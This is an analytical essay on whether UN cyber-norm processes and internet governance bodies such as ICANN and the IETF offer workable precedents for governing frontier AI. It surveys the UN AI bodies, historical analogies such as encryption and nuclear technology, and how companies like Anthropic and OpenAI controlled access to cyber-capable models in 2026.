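# Where cyber and internet governance precedents fail for frontier AI

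## The cyber and internet institutions offered as models for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. A small number of companies make these systems, mainly in the United States and China, and no worldwide body has authority over them. Diplomats and scholars who want one often argue from precedents, which are earlier cases of governance that they think give reason to expect or recommend something for AI. Two precedents from related fields are the long series of United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace and the group of bodies that manage the shared workings of the internet.

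The UN cyber talks and the internet governance bodies both deal with computer networks, but they have different members and powers. The UN talks take place between governments and deal with what states do to one another. Internet governance is mostly the work of engineers, companies and non-profit organisations, and deals with making networks work together. The UN Group of Governmental Experts drew this distinction in its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the main product of the UN talks so far, when it asked that UN work on state behaviour not duplicate other forums' work on internet governance.

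### The UN cyber norms process

The UN cyber norms process began with a General Assembly resolution in 1998 and led to a permanent forum that started work in 2026. It covers how states use what UN documents call information and communications technologies (ICTs).

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), without a vote on 4 December of that year. The text names no sponsor, but *Global Cyber Security* (Meyer, 2026), a short history by an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, attributes the initiative to Russia. The resolution called on states to discuss threats to information security in multilateral settings. It also invited them to send the Secretary-General their views on the issue in general, on the definition of basic terms, and on whether international principles would be advisable. It put the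 subject on the next year's agenda but imposed no duties.

Most of the substance came from Groups of Governmental Experts. Each group has perhaps fifteen or twenty members, nominated by governments, who meet in private for a couple of years and issue a substantive report only if every member agrees. There have been six groups since 2004. The first and fifth produced only procedural reports, according to *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

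| Years | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | First expert group | Procedural report only |
| 2009–10 | Second expert group | Consensus report: existing agreements already include relevant norms |
| 2012–13 | Third expert group | Consensus report: international law applies to state use of ICTs |
| 2014–15 | Fourth expert group | Consensus report: eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Fifth expert group | No agreement on a final report |
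| 2019–21 | Sixth expert group | Consensus report |
| 2019–21 | First Open-Ended Working Group | Report adopted in 2021 |
| 2021–25 | Second Open-Ended Working Group | Consensus report setting up a permanent forum |
| 2026– | Global Mechanism | First substantive session in July 2026 |

In 2013, the fifteen members of the UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed for the first time that international law applies in cyberspace, though some secondary accounts date the agreement to 2015. Their *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) states that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". The twenty experts in the 2015 group credited this statement to the 2013 report and turned to the harder question of how the law applies. They singled out Charter principles such as sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes and non-intervention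 in other states' affairs. More cautiously, they also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction from the law of armed conflict. Meyer finds that the discussion of how any of this applies to particular cyber operations was still unresolved in 2025.

The same experts agreed the eleven norms that people usually have in mind when they cite the UN process as a success. In the order and lettering of the 2015 report, states should:

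- (a) cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices;
- (b) weigh all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of establishing who was responsible, and the extent of the consequences;
- (c) not knowingly let their territory serve for internationally wrongful acts that use ICTs;
- (d) consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs;
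- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory;
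- (i) take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share what they know about remedies;
- (k) not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with cyber incidents), and not use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

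The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, so the norms forbid nothing that international law otherwise allows. They are meant to record what states expect of each other, as a standard for judging each other's conduct. The experts conceded that developing countries might be unable to carry out some of the measures until they had more capacity. The General Assembly later endorsed the norms by consensus, although Meyer thinks states have frequently breached them.

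China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed an international code of conduct for information security, but the 2015 group only noted the proposal. The underlying disagreement has continued through every change of format. Some states consider the existing framework sufficient and want it put into practice, while others want new, legally binding obligations.

The fifth UN Group of Governmental Experts ended in 2017 without consensus on a final report. On the last day of their final meeting, its members were still considering drafts on threats, norms, international law and other topics. The General Assembly then set up Open-Ended Working Groups, which any UN member could join. The first ran alongside the sixth expert group and reported in 2021. The second held eleven week-long sessions over four years under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, who had the group adopt annual progress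 reports that built on one another. It also produced a directory, in operation since May 2024, that gives diplomats and technical staff a named contact in other governments when an incident occurs. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including the plan for a permanent body.

That body is the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a five-year cycle, with a plenary session and meetings of two thematic groups in each of the first four years, then a conference to review how the arrangement works. One group takes up specific security problems and the other takes up capacity building, which means helping states that lack skills or equipment. Both are due to meet for the first time in December 2026. The chair changes every two years. The plenary held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24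 July 2026. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), a notice from the European Union's diplomatic service, lists the five parts of the agenda as threats, international law, norms, confidence-building and capacity building. The Mechanism keeps the eleven norms unchanged, along with the consensus rule, under which one objecting state can block a decision.

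### The bodies that run the internet

Internet governance has no comparable single history, because no one body governs the internet. Three organisations come up most often in arguments about AI, and they differ a good deal in what they can decide.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards that let machines from different makers exchange data, such as rules for how data travels across networks and how browsers encrypt web traffic. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, not for a country or an employer. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. The chair judges whether the group has reached it, which requires dealing with objections but not satisfying every objector. A steering group of senior engineers then approves the document for publication. The IETF decides what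 a standard contains but cannot order anyone to use it. Companies adopt its standards mainly because they need to connect with everyone else.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit corporation, founded in California in 1998, that coordinates the identifiers that must be unique across the internet. It manages the top of the domain name system, the master list of endings such as .org and .jp, and allocates large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, which distribute them further. Its board decides whether to admit new generic endings, and its contracts bind the companies that operate those endings and many of the companies that sell names under them. Governments advise the board through a committee, and the board must consider their advice but can reject it. Until 2016 the US government supervised ICANN's central functions under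 a contract. ICANN is the only one of the three institutions that makes decisions others are legally obliged to follow. Its authority covers only names and numbers, and does not extend to what people publish online or what software they run.

The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly conference, held under UN auspices since 2006, when it first met in Athens. Officials, engineers, company staff, academics and campaigners attend to discuss public policy for the internet. Governments called for the Forum at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2005, but gave it no oversight role and specified that its process would be non-binding. It makes no decisions, so any effect it has depends on participants taking ideas to bodies that can act on them.

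The IETF and ICANN are technical stewards: specialists in these bodies maintain shared standards or resources, and others follow their decisions. The Internet Governance Forum is a venue for discussion. Someone who recommends "the internet governance model" for AI could mean either of these two very different kinds of institution.

### Frontier models, agents and their makers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available, and the same system can write software, summarise a contract and interpret a photograph. Which models qualify changes with each new release, and governments have no common way of defining the category. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,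 2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". The order also lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing.

An agent is a model connected through software to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. A model on its own returns text or images to its user, while an agent can change files, send messages and operate other computers, including ones that belong to someone else. These actions are close to the conduct that the cyber norms address.

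Developers make models available in two main ways. Hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, run on computers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. Users reach them over the internet, and the operator can log what users do and cut them off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released its main models this way. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

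Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI. When France hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with heads of government, along with the business software company Salesforce and several start-ups. Chinese developers are the main competitors missing from that list. The hardware is similarly concentrated. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries combined.

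### What the UN's AI bodies may do

The panel behind that estimate is one of two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025. Their terms are in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The United Nations (2026) chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel synthesises existing research. It may publish one summary report a year, add briefs on particular themes, consult outside experts and update the UN General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly's resolution requires the annual report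 to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and does not empower the panel to inspect a model or demand records from a company. When the panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policy, saying that this would politicise the evidence.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The Assembly set it up for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share practices. Its regular product is a summary that the two co-chairs write in their own name, so no government commits itself to anything by attending. The one step towards negotiation is that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments in search of "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement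 on digital cooperation. At that review the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in a Brookings discussion observed that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

The UN General Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military domain, whereas the cyber talks that diplomats hold up as a model began as a matter of international security. The 2015 experts opened their account of threats by noting that a number of states were developing ICT capabilities for military purposes. Because the AI Dialogue excludes the military domain, a cyber-style norm about what states may do to each other with AI would need another forum, at least where armed forces are concerned.

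The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the organisers' page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total turnout vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project, gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, gave figures of 2,200 participants and over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's report of an event where he spoke. The organisers' count of delegations is the safest figure. By any of these counts, the meeting was far broader than an expert group of twenty.

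In their summary the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
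- respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must run through the whole life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to convene the work.

None of the four would limit what a developer may build or release. This may be partly because of what governments wanted from the meeting. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

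### Why the comparison comes so readily

Much of the cyber precedent's appeal is practical, because the cyber and AI processes overlap in people and timing. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue with Tammsaar and two weeks later chaired the Global Mechanism's first substantive session in New York. EU Cyber Direct sees a rare chance to connect two fields that have developed apart, but warns that having the same chair is no substitute for a theory of how they should converge. The overlap was also brief. López's term at the Mechanism covers its first two years, but on 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea to co-chair the 2027 Dialogue.

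The subjects are converging too. Attackers can use AI to make intrusion cheaper and faster, and at the July session the EU named the cybersecurity implications of AI among its priorities for the Mechanism. The Geneva Dialogue met in the same week as a follow-up forum to the summit process that produced the Internet Governance Forum. A civil society report, which CADE summarises in *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, urged the Dialogue's co-chairs to attend the Forum and consult there. Diplomats newly assigned to AI already work with these institutions.

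Familiarity is a weak reason to expect that they will work for AI. That depends on how the domains compare on five points:

- **Who holds the decisive capability**, meaning the ability to produce or withhold the effects that the rules are there to limit. The UN norms are addressed to states, and private companies build frontier AI.
- **How investigators and governments attribute harm.** Norm (b) already acknowledges the difficulty for cyber incidents. With an agent, the developer, the user and the system's own unplanned behaviour all come into the inquiry.
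- **What technical communities can achieve.** Engineers at the IETF agree on standards that every network gains from sharing. An AI developer that holds back a product may simply lose ground to one that does not.
- **How fast the technology changes** compared with diplomacy, given that the cyber talks took more than a quarter of a century to produce a permanent forum.
- **What became of earlier warnings.** Officials have long predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks with sudden and catastrophic physical effects on a country, and people now cite the record of that prediction both for and against taking warnings about AI seriously.

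## When a precedent supports a conclusion about a new technology

An argument from precedent uses an earlier case to support a claim about a new one. Some writers on AI use such arguments to predict what will happen. They argue, for example, that export controls on encryption failed, so controls on AI models will fail too. Others use precedents to recommend a design. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, was a precedent for regulating technology (Elisabeth Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) similarly offers cyber policy as a blueprint.

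The remaining purpose of a precedent is to warn against a mistake. After the Second World War the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some scholars conclude from this that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

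Predicting that a result will recur requires the most evidence. Someone who recommends a design must show that it caused the good result, but can sometimes create a missing condition. A warning needs less evidence, because one case is enough to show that a mistake is possible. That may be reason enough to avoid the mistake if doing so has few drawbacks.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

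1. An earlier case had outcome O.
2. Condition C produced O.
3. C holds in the new case.
4. So we should expect O in the new case.

Most people who cite a precedent give the first and last steps of the argument but leave out the step that connects them, on which the argument depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from engineering. The equations for an ideal fluid resemble those for a twisted solid, so an engineer can build a fluid model to predict the stresses in a planned structure. A fluid and a steel beam differ in almost every way, but the prediction holds because it depends on the equations, which are similar for both. The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that each sound analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases, and that no general formula for comparing things can replace that fact (discussed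 in Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*).

The argument can fail at any step. The first step fails if O did not happen or happened only in part. If Meyer is right that states often breach the eleven UN cyber norms, the norms are a better precedent for getting states to agree than for changing how they behave.

Step 2 fails if something other than C produced O. This is usually the hardest step to check because the same case rarely recurs without C. Hatz finds that scholars of the nuclear precedent admit they have only one case and cannot see how it would otherwise have turned out.

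Step 3 is to check whether C is present now. Even if it is, the conclusion may not follow, because something in the new case may stop C from working or because the conclusion goes beyond O. A failed argument also doesn't prove the opposite, since O may still come about for some other reason.

The steps also show that a difference between two technologies counts against a precedent only if it affects the condition that made the precedent work. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that AI is software, that private companies build it, that it has uses across the whole economy, that it changes fast and that experts disagree about its dangers. Suppose the case for such an agency is that nuclear inspection works because inspectors can track physical material. Private ownership does not affect that condition, since inspectors can count a company's stock as well as a government's. The fact that AI is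 software does affect it, unless inspectors can count something else, such as the chips that developers need.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, state nearly every step of the argument, so a reader who disagrees can see which one to dispute. They argue that negotiating a central institution for a new technology tends to be hard when a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest, or when states and industry differ widely in what they know. They find both conditions in AI, and so expect long negotiations.

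### RAND's comparison with four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people already propose borrowing from how they are governed, and because they differ greatly from one another.

| Technology | Could endanger people or national security | Has both civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Depends on physical things that governments can control |
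|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries apply only to a particular period. The internet's "no" on risk describes its early years, before anyone connected critical infrastructure to it, and Vermeer rates genetic engineering as it stood in the mid-1970s.

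He draws three lessons. The first is about consensus on what the rules are for, and his best evidence comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments because they feared that modified microbes might cause cancer in people, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions that would allow the work to continue.

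Four decades later, scientists called for a similar pause on heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, and other researchers who knew of his work had not stopped him. Asilomar had dealt with technical risks in a small community, whereas by 2018 the dispute was also about ethics and involved far more people and money.

This contrast within one field is stronger evidence than the table. Researchers handled physical material in both periods, so controllable assets cannot explain why only the earlier pause held. Loss of consensus can explain the difference, although growing commercial interest may also have contributed. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. He points out that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call for a pause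 in 2023 and that many signatories ignored it.

The second lesson is that governments find physical things much easier to control than knowledge or software. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. States guard their nuclear secrets too, but cannot undo a leak. The products of AI development, such as model weights and code, are digital, so the nuclear model is of limited use unless AI also depends on some physical asset that governments can monitor.

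Vermeer finds that governance works better when officials and developers cooperate from the start. The US government paid for the early research behind the internet, was one of its first important customers, and then deliberately left the standards to private organisations. In genetic engineering, bodies such as the US National Academies helped researchers turn norms they already shared into guidelines. Encryption companies, by contrast, felt shut out of decisions about their own products.

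Vermeer matches different governance models to different scenarios for AI. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on controllable physical assets, he thinks elements of nuclear governance may suit it. Internet governance may suit AI that poses minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering and advises caution about repeating the encryption controls. This is a problem for anyone who recommends the internet model for frontier AI, because proposals to govern frontier AI usually assume that it could do serious harm. The scenarios also leave out the common case of a frontier model that is very expensive to train but cheap to copy once its developer publishes the weights.

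### What reviewers of AI analogies have found

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that critics who focus on the differences between nuclear technology and AI miss much of what these works do. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening its infrastructure. Others point out that great powers seriously discussed giving up national control of nuclear weapons in the years after 1944, and conclude that equally drastic proposals for AI deserve consideration. Hatz also considers it useful to show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

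She is right that AI need not closely resemble nuclear technology for scholars to borrow a concept or add to a list of options. But neither use gives a reason to expect that any option will succeed. To justify that expectation, a scholar still has to identify C and find it in AI.

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and electricity. Each directs policymakers to different problems. Those who think of AI as a product tend to rely on product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development. Such framings can also shape institutions. The US military treats cyberspace as a domain of conflict, like land or sea, and this framing widened its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the effect of framing has limits. In a 2011 experiment, participants who read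 about crime as a "virus" favoured public-health measures more than those who read about it as a "beast", though most in both groups still preferred law and order.

The survey recommends asking which features an analogy hides and which other analogies would fit the same feature. For example, disclosing software flaws helps defenders when they can repair those flaws. They may have no comparable way to repair the social weaknesses that a persuasive AI system could exploit, so the software precedent may not support publishing AI research freely.

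### The dispute over internet governance

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, draws three lessons from internet governance in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023): bring all affected groups into the process, include poorer countries from the beginning, and give civil society a voice. He reasons that the issues are too complex for states or companies to settle alone. The lesson about poorer countries is a warning, since he thinks internet governance set out to include them and a digital divide opened anyway. The other two are recommendations, and for these he mostly asserts that broad participation produced the good results, without separating it from other possible causes, such as the engineers' shared need to connect their networks.

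Hall, O'Hara and Noro (2025), in *Five AIMS*, take a different route. Hall and O'Hara had earlier described four ideals behind internet governance, plus a fifth, the hacker ethic, that lives off the others. They now apply all five to AI as "management strategies", which the Atlantic Council's *Five AI management strategies* explains:

- open: shared innovation for the public good;
- bourgeois: progress on condition that rights and civility are secure;
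- paternal: limits on what AI applications may bring about;
- commercial: markets and investors decide;
- hacking: software as a means of challenging authority.

This is a classification of what governments and companies want. It can help a diplomat see why two delegations disagree, even if AI and the internet work quite differently. Because it doesn't depend on how either technology works, it cannot show that any of the five strategies will succeed.

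Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, disputes the comparison at step 3. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026), he attributes internet governance to a "unique" meeting of time, place and people. The network was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over administration of it, and the engineers who had built it were there to design the institutions. Domain names also had to be unique, so ICANN could fund itself by charging for them. People at the time wanted a single internet, but Mok doubts that anyone sane wants a single AI. Governments prefer a choice of systems, and many regard a national AI capability as protection for their language and culture.

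If Mok is right, nobody should expect an ICANN for AI to develop as the original did. He still wants AI governance to have the bottom-up decisions and shared power he values in the internet's institutions, and says that learning from a precedent does not require a perfect analogy. His aims are close to those of Komaitis, who argued in 2026 that AI lacks a shared aim.

The historian Röhrlich argues that the clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was partly a result of governance, not only a condition for it. She notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because states disagreed about where the line was. Governments drew it through years of political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The lack of such a line for AI today is a common objection to the nuclear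 comparison, but on her account it is weak evidence that governance must fail. Her evidence comes from nuclear history, however, where negotiators at least had a physical material to measure.

### A worked example: encryption and model weights

One example is the claim that controls on model weights will fail because export controls on encryption failed. Encryption was almost entirely a government concern in the United States until the 1970s. Then academics invented public key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for many civilian uses. The National Security Agency tried to restrict the research, met resistance, and in 1979 began talks with universities that led to an agreement on limited security reviews.

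Over the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. Meanwhile banks, online shops and hospitals came to depend on encryption, and the earlier agreement broke down. In 1996 a National Research Council report found that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Within a few years, legislation and free-speech rulings had helped end most of the controls.

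The controls failed only in part. Vermeer judges that they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still obtain it. They therefore went some way toward slowing general use but did not keep strong encryption from determined adversaries. He also lists drawbacks. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption left security holes that specialists were still finding in 2023.

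Vermeer's account suggests several causes of the failure: software and published ideas are easy to copy, foreign firms sold substitutes, American law protects speech, and business turned against the policy. These causes operated together, so we cannot tell from the history how much each contributed.

**Do the same causes apply to model weights?** Ease of copying applies fully to open-weight models, and Vermeer warns against policies that depend on controlling the distribution of weights. It applies less to hosted models, because a programmer who understood a published encryption method could write a working version, but someone who understands how a frontier model works still has to pay for the training or steal the file. DeepSeek and others publish their weights, so foreign substitutes exist, but these weaken a control only if they are good enough for the buyer's purpose. The free-speech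 rulings do not settle how a court would treat a file of trained parameters.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls will probably not keep them from determined users, though they might slow wider adoption. The encryption case is weak evidence about weights that a developer keeps secret. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for those, though a discouraging one. Hatz cites Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through its security.

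Vermeer also thinks that the security risks of encryption were probably smaller than the risks people now consider for AI. The prediction still holds, because a dangerous file is as easy to copy as a harmless one. But the difference in risk may justify a government in seeking a partial and expensive delay for AI, even if such a delay was not justified for encryption.

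## Who holds the decisive capability: states or companies

Cyber operations have a reputation as the business of states, and frontier AI as the business of companies. Both descriptions run together four things that different parties can hold:

- **ownership of the infrastructure**, such as cables, data centres and widely used software;
- **possession of the most powerful tools**;
- **the expertise to judge** what those tools can do;
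- **legal power** over whoever has the tools.

The decisive capability depends mostly on the last three. A telecoms company may own the cable that carries an attack but be unable to launch one or even recognise it.

| | Cyber operations around 2015 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the infrastructure | Mostly telecoms, cloud and software companies | Mostly cloud companies and AI developers |
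| Who has the most powerful tools | Military and intelligence agencies of a few states | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Who can judge the tools | The same agencies, plus security companies and independent researchers | Mainly the developers, plus some government institutes and outside testers |
| Who has legal power over the holders | The governments to which those agencies belong | The governments of the countries where the developers are based |

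The main change between 2015 and 2026 was in who held the strongest tools. In 2015 they belonged to agencies of governments that took part in the UN talks, so a norm addressed to states reached the people who could carry out the worst operations, whether or not they obeyed it. By 2026 companies had the tools and much of the expertise, while governments still had legal power over them. Private ownership of infrastructure alone cannot explain why cyber norms would fail for AI, because companies owned most of it in both periods.

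### Why the most damaging cyber operations stayed with a few states

Almost anyone can carry out a simple cyber operation. Criminals working alone have stolen money and data and damaged networks. High-impact operations are far harder, according to the Blavatnik School of Government essay *The Digital Security Equilibrium*. Its examples are Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme that came to light in 2010, and Russia's 2015 attack on the French television station TV5 Monde. Such operations took years of preparation, skilled staff, an organisation to direct them, some luck, and servers and accounts that investigators would struggle to trace to the attacker. Few groups outside governments could pay for all this.

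The leak of EternalBlue shows how much of that barrier a stolen tool might remove. EternalBlue was an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one in how Microsoft Windows shares files. The US National Security Agency developed it for its own operations, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

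North Korea's WannaCry attack used the EternalBlue exploit to spread in May 2017, and Russia's NotPetya attack did the same in June. The Blavatnik School of Government essay puts the economic harm from the two attacks at more than $10 billion within six weeks. Criminals also used the exploit, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

The EternalBlue leak gave other groups free use of an expensive American tool, which counts against the idea that secrecy and cost would keep such tools with their makers. But states were still responsible for the two most damaging attacks that used it. NotPetya also took more than a leaked exploit, since its operators first broke into a Ukrainian accounting software company and sent the malicious code out with the company's updates. EternalBlue made indiscriminate damage much easier, but it would have helped less with another Stuxnet,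 which would still require detailed knowledge of the equipment at one particular site.

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold governments spyware called Pegasus that could secretly take over a target's phone. Normally, only the most capable states had been able to do this. A government without the specialists to build such a tool could now buy one. NSO denies selling it inappropriately, but the United States has sanctioned the company. States can therefore use a capability without developing it, though Pegasus is a tool for espionage, and its spread does not show that companies will sell the means to destroy a power station.

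NSO is a closer precedent for an AI developer than a military cyber unit is. A private company had the tool and the expertise, and Israel's defence ministry had legal power over its exports. Under the UN norms, states were already supposed to try to stop the spread of malicious tools, but this did not prevent the spyware trade. Britain and France began a separate diplomatic effort on commercial spyware, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. According to the Blavatnik School essay, global governance has so far been able to do little about the problem. This suggests the cyber norms were weak where companies held the capability, even before anyone applied them to AI.

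### Who owns the computing power

AI computing power has moved from public to private hands within a few years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of total performance in a dataset of 500 machines rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the remainder. These figures are estimates, since the dataset runs only to early 2025 and covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, but they strongly suggest that governments do not own the means of building frontier AI.

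Owning infrastructure matters more for frontier AI than it did for cyber operations. A company with enough AI chips can train a powerful model or decide whose models it will run, whereas owning cables gives a telecoms company no exploits. Attackers and defenders also need computing power. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the medium-term cyber risk to the financial system and the wider economy depends on who has access to the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what economic incentives they face.

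Governments can rent computing power or buy access to models, and they can pass laws about both. But when a developer finishes training a model, its staff are normally the first to learn what it can do and to decide who may use it. In 2026 two American companies decided who could use models capable of finding and exploiting serious software flaws.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In tests, 72.4% of its attempts to develop a working exploit succeeded. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public.

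Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip company Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

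In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to join its Claude Mythos preview. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new group included power, water, telecoms and healthcare organisations, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose partners for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Arora (2026) in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries*.

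These choices had diplomatic consequences. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Most of the 14 countries it names are in Europe, and the others are Canada and a few in the Asia-Pacific region, including India. None is in Africa or Latin America, but this may reflect incomplete reporting, because Anthropic had not published a full list. Even so, a company was deciding which countries could start repairing flaws in their infrastructure early, a matter that the UN cyber talks would have treated as cooperation between states.

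OpenAI also restricted its cyber models. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to partners for testing, and it runs an access programme called Daybreak. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. The company planned to use Daybreak to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards. As with Glasswing, the developer decided which users to trust.

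However, neither company could act entirely as it chose. NDTV Profit's *Explained* quotes Anthropic as saying it would deploy the successor model, Mythos 5, through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government". Within days, the government showed that its power extended well beyond collaboration.

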